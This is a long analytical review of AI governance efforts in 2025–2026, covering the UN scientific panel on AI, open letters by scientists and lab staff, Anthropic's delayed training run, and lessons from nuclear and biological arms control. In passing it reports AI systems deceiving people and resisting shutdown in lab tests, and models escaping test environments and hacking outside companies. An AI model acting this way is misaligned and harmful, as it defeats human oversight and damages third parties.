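Other items are harder to separate. The agenda includes tougher tests of how well a model can attack computer systems, which a developer could also use to train a model to attack them. Work on making systems follow their specifications would also make them more useful, which is the problem Guest and Williams raised about US–China talks. Casper and Mindermann accept that parties may compete in some areas of the agenda, and claim only that part of it is safe to share.

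The comparison with aircraft also leaves out regulators. Manufacturers and airlines have to meet safety rules whether or not they see the benefit, and AI developers mostly don't have to. Casper and Mindermann seem aware of this, writing that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. A list of research priorities can't supply those reasons, but it can help funders decide what to pay for, and it gives engineers in Shanghai and San Francisco a topic their employers may let them discuss with each other.

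### Forty members from 2,600 candidates

The United Nations wanted a scientific panel on AI that belonged to every country. An advisory body proposed one in 2024. In 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 seats, according to the United Nations (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list of members, and the Assembly voted on the whole list at once.

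The General Assembly approves most such lists of appointees without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that on 12 February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to any attempt to regulate a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition.

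Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the member Russia had nominated, who it said helped to manage a large state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreements.

Britain had reason to ask about rules for the UN's AI panel, because governments hadn't written any. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that those countries wanted governments to be loosely linked to the panel, with some say over its administration and more over its membership. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution. At the IPCC, an assembly of all the member states sets the rules on drafting, approval and conflicts of interest. The AI panel has no such assembly, so its two co-chairs and up to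 three vice-chairs must write the rules themselves while also producing a report every year.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) suggested one intermediate design, in which experts would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council would review it and add footnotes. That would have let political representatives object without rewriting the science.

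### The preliminary report

The members, whom the Assembly had appointed in February, wrote the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) in about six weeks and released it on 1 July. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Their main findings, from the launch and from Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, were these:

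- **Pace.** The length of software task that AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. On a test of 2,500 questions that experts had designed to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.
- **Concentration.** The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025.
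- **Control.** Nobody knew how to guarantee that advanced systems would follow instructions. In laboratory tests some had deceived people or resisted attempts to shut them down.
- **Harm to users.** The panel documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health problems.
- **Gaps.** The evidence didn't support confident conclusions about jobs, the wider economy or the environment.

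The first figure shows why nobody wanted to copy the IPCC's timetable. Even at the slower rate, the length of tasks that agents can handle would double ten times during a six-year assessment, so it would be about a thousand times as long by the time governments approved the summary.

Much of this, including the dilemma about evidence, was already in Bengio's other report. Agreement between the two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because Bengio leads both. He also sits on the committee that steered the Singapore Consensus, as do Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who convened the first of the dialogues with him at Ditchley and are senior advisers to his safety report. A small group of respected scientists is speaking through several institutions, which helps keep their advice consistent but means that a mistake they share could appear in the work of every institution.

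### Why the co-chairs recommend nothing

At the launch, reporters kept asking what governments should do. One asked why the panel hadn't proposed an international body to examine models before release. The question was topical because the US government had just let Anthropic restore two models it had made the company switch off. Bengio and Ressa declined to answer, as they had before.

Bengio's reason was that facts and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the facts. In the United Nations transcript, he mentions "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries and says that people who had seen it advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. The Global Dialogue would handle policy. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions would be "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

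A reporter from the news agency AFP raised the best objection, asking whether there was a limit to what description could do, since the IPCC had spent its early decades describing climate change and that hadn't worked. Bengio replied that he and many colleagues do argue for policies, though not as members of the panel. This division of labour is reasonable, but it relies on somebody else to turn the evidence into policy, and the Global Dialogue has so far arranged only one more session.

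The line between findings and recommendations is also less clear than Bengio suggested. Ressa told the same reporters that the panel's strongest "directional claim" was that governments should shift from policing individual posts to regulating the systems that spread them, which is hard to distinguish from a recommendation. Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the panel in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, but singles out as sensible a related passage that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. The panel could stay neutral partly because Secretary-General Guterres, who spoke first, had already told governments, "Do not wait."

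### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The co-chairs presented their findings on 6 July in Geneva, at the first session of the Global Dialogue, which was open to all 193 member states and to companies, academics and campaigners. People and organisations had sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank *capacity-building* first, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions they need to use AI. Most of the other groups put safety first.

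Most governments have no frontier laboratory and can do little about how Anthropic or Alibaba trains its models, but they can ask for training for their people and cheaper access to computers. China had already urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", a position that is popular with developing countries and doesn't require China to restrain its own developers. The panel's finding on concentration gives governments without a laboratory a respectable argument for such help, since a country that can't test or build advanced AI has to accept what others decide.

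Building AI capacity can support safety, because a country needs trained people before it can check whether a model is safe. But the two topics compete for time at a two-day meeting, and a government that attends to seek computing resources may lose interest in a panel that mostly describes dangers.

The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Union asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline. At a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, several experts thought the Geneva session had given developing countries their first real chance to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

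### Is the UN panel independent?

Two days after the co-chairs spoke in Geneva, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a careful criticism of the panel, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that outsiders have no means of checking the panel's independence, though they don't accuse anyone of dishonesty. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and a fund connected with the Omidyar Network, whose money comes from the technology industry) but didn't disclose the amounts or conditions. It also published no declarations of its members' interests. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

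The complaint also covers what the panel wrote. The panel warned that developers often assess their own systems, but it relied heavily on figures from developers and people close to them. Its mandate was to document disagreement as well as consensus, but it presented a broad consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point". It gave more space to frontier AI and catastrophe than to harm from existing systems, and didn't explain this choice. Tucker and colleagues point out that this emphasis matches the research of some prominent members.

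Bengio and colleagues dropped bias and similar subjects from their safety report partly because they understood that the UN panel would cover them. If the UN panel treats them thinly, neither body will have covered them adequately.

The co-chairs had partly answered this at the launch. Ressa said that 40 people from different backgrounds don't drift towards the most alarming claim, because contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She described the findings that remained as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The panel is also better protected from government influence than the IPCC, because its members serve in a personal capacity and no assembly of governments edits their text.

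This is a good defence against the charge of exaggeration, but it confirms the criticism about disagreement. If members negotiate down to what they all accept, readers can't tell which of the omitted dangers most members believed in and which they all dismissed. Six weeks may have been too little time for them to do better.

The other complaints are easier to fix. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations, and even the IPCC has a committee that reviews declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues ask for published declarations, rules on when members must stand aside, pooled funding, and a clearer separation between the panel and its secretariat, which is in a UN office that has its own policies to promote. According to Oweke, member states had wanted to avoid relying on that office. The panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027 and could adopt the simpler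 measures before then. Dignum served on the body that recommended creating the panel, so at least one of the critics wanted it to succeed.

### Rival convenors

The UN's telecommunications agency has set up a body with quite different members, the AI for Good Global Commission. Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, helped to launch it on 2 July 2026. Its members, about 44 in all, include leaders from Estonia, Nigeria, Singapore and other countries, as well as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic. At its first meeting, on 8 July, the commission gave priority to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

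The commission includes people who could change how companies build AI, which the scientific panel can't do. But the companies have chosen, or at least accepted, an agenda that carries little risk for them, since nobody has asked the executives to give anything up and people who come online may become customers.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to help other countries develop their own AI. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion were unimpressed, noting that no Western countries and few African ones had signed. They thought that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing free models than through diplomacy.

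China still takes part in the other forums. It nominated an adviser to Bengio's safety report and supported the UN panel, and Guterres spoke at the Shanghai conference where the 29 countries signed. The United States has taken less part in shared assessments and prefers groups it leads. One is Pax Silica, an alliance to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which had 24 signatories by the summer. Some of the experts worried that governments would end up choosing between an American group and a Chinese one, neither of which has a scientific panel at its centre.

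### What governments have done with the reports

When the second safety report came out, Bengio told Transformer that the slow progress on managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He expected informal coordination from the Delhi summit rather than treaties.

Two cases of direct use are plausible. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires certain incidents to be reported, and its four risk categories draw on the first safety report and a study the state commissioned. The safety report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic effects also appears in Chinese AI law. Both claims are hard to check because they come from a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming the speakers. If they are right, officials in two rival countries are using the same scientists' categories to decide what to count, which should make incidents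 easier to compare later.

Borrowing a classification falls far short of restraining a developer. The European Union supports both Bengio's report and the UN panel, but in the summer of 2026 it postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. The United States, which had backed neither, took the most drastic step of the year in June, when its Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. The department reversed the order after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues note that officials acted at their own discretion and followed no process set down in law. There is no sign that they consulted either panel.

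## Open letters and declarations on AI by scientists, laureates and laboratory staff

Unlike the UN panel, which makes no recommendations, an open letter usually makes one. An organiser writes a short text and signatories, who may never meet, add their names online, so thousands can take part for much less than the cost of a conference. But signing doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. Scientists, celebrities, Nobel laureates and laboratory staff have signed several such appeals on AI since 2023, mostly with no visible effect. A letter from AI company employees in July 2026 may be the exception, because within seven weeks the leaders of four major laboratories had publicly supported slowing down.

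### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed the letter, along with tens of thousands of others.

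No major laboratory paused, and Musk started a competing one, xAI, the same year. The inventors of recombinant DNA had signed the biologists' moratorium of 1974, but few signers of the pause letter were training large models, and those who were had no way to check whether their rivals had stopped.

Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign a one-sentence statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Presumably they could sign it because it didn't call for a halt to any work.

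### A prohibition with two conditions

The institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with a "Statement on Superintelligence". It had more than 800 signatories at its launch, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

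These conditions closely resemble those the Washington summit set for gene-edited babies in 2015, and they share the same weakness, since nobody is responsible for declaring that a scientific consensus exists or that the public has agreed.

The signatories also seem to have understood the text differently. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio describes what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry thinks there is no need to pursue it at all. All three views are compatible with a text of about thirty words, but legislators drafting a law would have to choose between them.

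The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Both Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed, which makes the demand hard to dismiss as partisan.

The institute released a poll at the same time, in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which doesn't follow, since a person can want regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first. The Pro-Human AI Declaration repeated the demand for a prohibition in March 2026,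 but no government is known to have adopted one.

### The laureates at the Vatican

Some declarations come out of meetings. From 14 to 16 July 2026, more than 200 people gathered at Castel Gandolfo, the pope's summer retreat, for the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) lists among them laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics, nuclear weapons researchers, religious leaders, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Vatican hosted the assembly, and the organisers built it around Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of that May, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which urged people not to leave the main decisions about AI to technology elites. A smaller assembly in Chicago a year earlier brought together about 20 laureates and 60 experts to discuss nuclear war (Nobel Laureate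 Assembly, 2025).

Pugwash was an organising partner, and its secretary general, the physicist Karen Hallberg, gave a keynote on the first day. The day before the assembly, Pugwash held its own one-day workshop in Rome. Its *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) describes 20 specialists discussing AI in early-warning systems and in arms control, and says the workshop's report should not be taken as a consensus statement. Pugwash did its best work during the Cold War in small discussions of this kind, while the large assembly was better suited to getting attention.

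More than a dozen laureates signed the resulting Rome Declaration in the city hall on 16 July, according to Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*. The text, Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), links AI to nuclear danger in four ways:

- AI inside nuclear systems leaves people little time for judgement in a crisis, or replaces their judgement altogether.
- AI strengthens cyberattacks, which could damage critical civilian and strategic infrastructure.
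- AI helps to spread false information, and without shared facts governments can't trust each other enough to verify an agreement.
- Job losses and economic competition over AI may worsen relations between nuclear-armed states.

The signatories asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that people keep meaningful control. They opposed letting AI systems improve themselves fully automatically unless someone can monitor and halt the process. They wanted governments and companies to set up shared mechanisms, such as verification, to make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible. They also called for all nuclear weapons to be eliminated within an agreed time. The declaration ends with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto's appeal to "remember your humanity".

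The demand that no automated system should make the final decision to launch is the least controversial, because the United States, Britain, France and China had already accepted human control in some form. A treaty would make the promise binding and could extend it to Russia and others. But it wouldn't cover the harder case in which an AI warning system reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. A human would still make the decision, but on evidence that nobody has time to check. The declaration doesn't define "reckless", so it is unclear whether the word applies to such a system.

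Another of its demands deals with this case better. It asks nuclear powers to allow more time for decisions and to give up *launch-on-warning*, the policy of firing before the other side's missiles land. A false alarm from AI or any other source would then be less likely to start a war.

The declaration probably had little influence on what Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on military AI that November, since their governments had settled the nuclear part of the question in 2024 and were already in regular talks. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who wrote that the declaration's practical value "will depend on what follows".

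### An appeal for human coexistence

In 2025 an independent roundtable had addressed the pope and world leaders with *Fraternity in the age of AI*, whose stated aim is peaceful human coexistence. The Rome signatories were concerned mainly with nuclear-armed states, while the roundtable was at least as concerned with life within a society. It would forbid AI systems to make life-or-death decisions in war, policing, border control, healthcare or the courts, and it asserts a "right of humans to live free of AI". It also asks people in power to listen to data workers and others harmed by the technology.

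The roundtable set much the same two conditions on superintelligence as the institute's statement, in similar words. It also called for a binding treaty and an independent institution with the power to enforce it. This would require rival states to accept an outside authority over a technology they are competing to lead, but the appeal says only that they must avoid an irresponsible race. The Rome Declaration is a little more practical here because it at least mentions verification.

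### Pacing the Frontier

Twelve days after the ceremony in Rome, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints the text, which argues as follows:

1. The leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research.
2. AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it.
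3. Society may therefore need to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.
4. Nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down together.

The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and later more than 1,290 (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*). By one rough count based on LinkedIn, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, although OpenAI wrote only that the world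 would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

The letter was therefore hardly a revolt. Its signatories in 2026 made no threats, whereas OpenAI's employees had brought Sam Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies had signed a letter earlier in 2026 urging them to resist the Pentagon's pressure for looser limits on military AI. OpenAI took a Pentagon contract during the same dispute. Employees can force a company to change a decision when enough of them are ready to leave, but signing a letter doesn't by itself show that they are.

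A company can also endorse a letter without giving up much. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on 24 July, four days before the staff letter appeared, Nvidia's Jensen Huang rallied OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft behind a letter supporting open-weight models. Anyone can download and modify such models, so each powerful one released makes a later slowdown harder to enforce. OpenAI backed both letters within a week. The letters don't strictly contradict each other, but a serious plan for pacing would have to specify which models should stay closed.

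Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the staff letter was too soft. He objected that it opens by saying a good outcome "is not guaranteed", when some experts think AI is more likely than not to destroy civilisation. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or human extinction. The blogger thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but defends it, because it let people who disagree about extinction sign the same letter. This seems right, because the letter was meant to show how many insiders wanted the option of slowing down. Although the text is vague about the danger, it makes one request that outsiders can check, which is for government funding of such tools.

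### The chief executives' September

On Saturday 12 September 2026 Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) covers the next nine hours. An hour later Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed at lunchtime. In the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. At about that time Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, with no formal way to enforce it.

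From the beginning, Amodei argued that American companies could safely slow down only by as much time as they led China, because otherwise Chinese projects that hadn't slowed down would overtake them. On this view, the limit depends on an estimate of China's progress, and the companies would have good commercial reasons to estimate a small lead.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". (*Regulatory capture* means that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour, for instance by making them too expensive for smaller competitors.)

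### The delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet "a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). More than 100 technical employees moved from building more capable models to areas such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

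Amodei still opposed a general pause, but wanted a law with these main parts:

- developers of commercial models would have to assess their risks;
- government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models;
- independent evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access";
- the government could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

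He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Acting alone, the company accepted less than a quarter of the wait its chief executive would require of everybody, as one would expect from the staff letter's argument about competition.

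Gangwar notes that Anthropic wants other AI companies to delay their models too. If they don't, a six-week delay at one company will do little to slow the field.

### Regulatory capture

Sacks responded to the November proposals by again alleging regulatory capture. He has a point about incentives, because Anthropic can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a start-up can. It had also completed the largest initial public offering on record eleven days before the announcement, so it had new shareholders to reassure. But the power to block training above a certain level of capability would affect frontier companies first, including Anthropic. Anthropic also narrowly passed a test that Sacks himself had proposed in September, by delaying a training run without waiting for the government.

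Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better criticism from the opposite direction to Sacks, who would leave safety to the developers. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race, and Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself or that Amodei should have so much power over the outcome, and would take the decision away from developers. Amodei's proposed law partly meets this objection, since the government could overrule Anthropic, but for now Anthropic alone decides how long its delay lasts.

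### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. Models had been breaking out of poorly secured tests and into other organisations' computers. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the scientists wanted an international body to set containment standards for the whole industry, keep a registry of serious incidents and eventually make it public. Until governments created this body, the scientists said, developers should isolate advanced models from outside networks at first and accept independent oversight. EFE's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* gives the number of signatories as 420.

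Of these appeals, this one is the most like what the biologists did at Asilomar in 1975, because it addresses a hazard that has already appeared and asks for specific laboratory precautions. But no funder has the power over AI companies that the NIH had over biologists.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had told Reuters four days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act gives the EU some power over companies that sell there, but it is less clear how much the Act would help when an American laboratory's unreleased model escapes from a test and breaks into a company in Asia. The scientists wanted an international body partly because such a case doesn't fall clearly under one jurisdiction.

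Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential risk. He may be right about the incidents, but this is a weak reason to reject the letter, since containment standards and incident registries are meant to address engineering failures. Aviation has both, even though aeroplanes don't threaten human survival.

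Two related steps came before the letter, so it can't have caused them. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. On 11 October the Trump administration stopped blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

### Leverage or outside events

Of these appeals, only "Pacing the Frontier" was followed fairly soon by a visible change in the companies' behaviour, and much of that change had begun before the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists what had already happened. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model had found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. On 4 June the company called for a globally coordinated mechanism for a pause. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents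 had escaped from a test and hacked at least two outside companies. Amodei, who signed the letter, did not need it to persuade him, as he had cited Mythos in a June essay as the clearest evidence of what AI could now do.

Musk's change of mind is also hard to credit to the signatories. His company was missing from the list, yet he backed Amodei within an hour. Meta had a substantial number of signatories, but Berkowitz does not include anyone from Meta among the leaders who endorsed a slower pace that day. If staff pressure had been the main cause, Meta's leaders would have been more likely than Musk to endorse it. The leaders had other reasons to act in September. Congressional elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were begging to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause.

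The letter probably helped the chief executives move together. Each had reason to fear slowing down alone, and the list showed that senior people at rival companies wanted the same option. The letter also gave them a phrase that sounded milder than "pause", and Amodei used that phrase as his title and Altman repeated it. The employees may have mattered more in November. Six days before Anthropic announced its delay, Allen (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the latest internal models. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether this influenced the decision, but a company that can't easily replace its researchers has to take their doubts seriously.

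The letter made its request to the US government, which has done less than the companies. In September, Sacks told CBS News that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The new talks with China might eventually produce some of the tools the employees asked for, but in November Trump still opposed global rules.

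## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were building the technology that worried them, as the biologists at Asilomar had been in 1975. Most of the scientists at Pugwash could only try to persuade others. The table compares the main cases on this and other points.

| Case | Convenor | Participants' control over the technology | Access to leaders | Commercial stakes | Means of verification | Output | Documented effect |
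|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | American physicists | High | Little, and little needed | Small | A committee read every paper | Delayed publication | American papers on fission stopped |
| Plan for international control, 1946 | US State Department | Low | American only | Moderate | International ownership and inspection | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Became US policy, then failed at the UN |
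| Pugwash and the Doty group, from 1957 | Scientists | Low | Both sides | Small | Satellites, for the 1972 treaty | Case against missile defences | Soviet scientists changed their minds; influence on the treaty disputed |
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Governments | None | Both sides | Small | Seismic stations and inspections | Joint report | Framed the talks; no full ban |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Biologists | High | Through their main funder | Small but growing | Local committees and grant conditions | Safety rules | Stricter official guidelines, widely followed |
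| Seismic stations, 1986 | NRDC and the Soviet Academy | None | Soviet only | Small | Seismometers near the test site | Monitoring data | Foreign monitoring became credible; US kept testing |
| Summits on heritable editing, from 2015 | National academies | High but scattered | Some | Growing | None | Statements against clinical use | A well-known norm; one proven breach |
| Mirror life warning, 2024 | Biologists | High | Little so far | Small | None | Call for a ban | Known research has stopped |
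| Asilomar AI principles, 2017 | Future of Life Institute | High for a few | Little | Very large | None | 23 principles | Quoted elsewhere; laboratories kept racing |
| Brookings–Tsinghua talks, from 2019 | Two research centres | None | Both sides | Very large | None | Shared points and a glossary | May have eased the 2024 nuclear statement |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from 2023 | AI scientists | High for a few | Mostly Chinese officials | Very large | Proposed, not built | Red lines and safety cases | Partial counterparts in policy; cause unclear |
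| AI safety report and UN panel, from 2023 | Britain; the UN | Low | By design, but the US stood aside | Very large | Not applicable | Summaries of evidence | Lawmakers reportedly borrowed categories |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | AI company employees | High | Their own chief executives | Very large | Asked for research on it | Open letter | Four chief executives backed slowing down; cause disputed |

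### Five explanations of success

A convening counts here as a success if the participants got most of what they asked for and the meeting probably helped. By that standard, the clear successes are the secrecy of 1940, the Asilomar rules of 1975 and, so far, the halt on mirror life. The missile treaty of 1972 is a possible success. There are five plausible explanations for why some convenings succeeded, but at least one case in the table counts against each.

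Being able to stop the work themselves may have helped the physicists succeed in 1940, when they only had to hold back their own papers, but this power achieves little if a competitor carries on. Szilard's group had full control of its own papers in 1939, and its secrecy plan still failed because Joliot-Curie wouldn't join. Several supporters of the 2017 AI principles ran leading laboratories, or soon would, and they went on racing.

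Enforcement by a funder or a state explains much of the compliance with the recombinant DNA guidelines, which the NIH attached to its grants, but not the 1974 moratorium, which scientists observed for seven months although nobody enforced it. China's power to imprison He Jiankui did not prevent his experiment, and the court acted only after the gene-edited children were born.

The missile treaty is the best evidence that scientists need leaders on both sides who will listen. But the leaders who sent experts to Geneva in 1958 had asked for their advice, and they still didn't agree on a full test ban.

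The missile treaty was also fairly easy to check, because satellites can photograph large radars and launchers. Seismologists could have verified a nuclear test ban by the late 1960s, but the superpowers went on testing for two more decades. The halt on work toward mirror bacteria seems to be holding even though nobody inspects laboratories for them.

The remaining factor is money. Nobody stood to make a lot of money soon from mirror bacteria, which helps to explain why researchers gave them up so readily. But there was little commercial interest in the outcome at Geneva either.

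Thirteen cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, particularly as Asilomar fits nearly all of them. A clearer common feature of the successes is that restraint required little sacrifice. The physicists delayed publication but kept experimenting. The biologists gave up only a few experiments, and not for long. The superpowers renounced defences that neither was about to build, and hardly anyone wanted a mirror bacterium.

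Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the success of arms control depends on whether a limit is feasible and whether states want it. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems. On this view, a nuclear test ban was feasible long before enough governments wanted one. A halt to frontier AI would require everyone who observed it to give up a great deal.

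### Where the analogies break down

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead the development of AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take this point from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who worried that companies might undervalue national interests. Because companies lead, a government also can't keep a treaty on AI just by giving orders to its own laboratories. Cloud providers, chip makers and developers would have to do much of the work of complying, and each has its own secrets to protect.

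Leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun also disagree about whether AI threatens human survival, whereas by 1946 nobody doubted that atomic bombs worked. This difference matters less than it might seem, because the biologists of 1975 disagreed about the danger too, but they could rank experiments by risk and the precautions were practical.

Biology is a better comparison than nuclear weapons on this point, because AI models and bacteria can both be copied. The nearest AI equivalent of the biologists' weakened bacteria is leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data, but a user of Evo 2 soon undid that exclusion.

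The difference in speed is harder to overcome. AI changes markedly within months, while the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body of seismologists, spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the monitoring system in the 1996 test-ban treaty.

AI also has many peaceful uses. CNAS, a Washington think tank, compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine in its summary of an article by Lamberth and Scharre. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), concluded that a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but that limits on particular uses might work.

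The Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer precedent for AI than any nuclear treaty. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the relevant research is spread around the world, involves private industry and mostly has legitimate uses. The precedent is discouraging, because the convention still has no formal system of verification after decades of negotiation.

### Why some analysts still use them

According to McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, some people welcome the nuclear analogy and others consider it an irrelevant distraction. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, is among those who find it useful despite key differences, and draws three lessons:

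- Norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions take them up.
- Organised epistemic communities can get arms control started.
- Many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise from the way the parts of a complex system interact, however careful the operators are. Assurances of "meaningful human control" are therefore largely inadequate.

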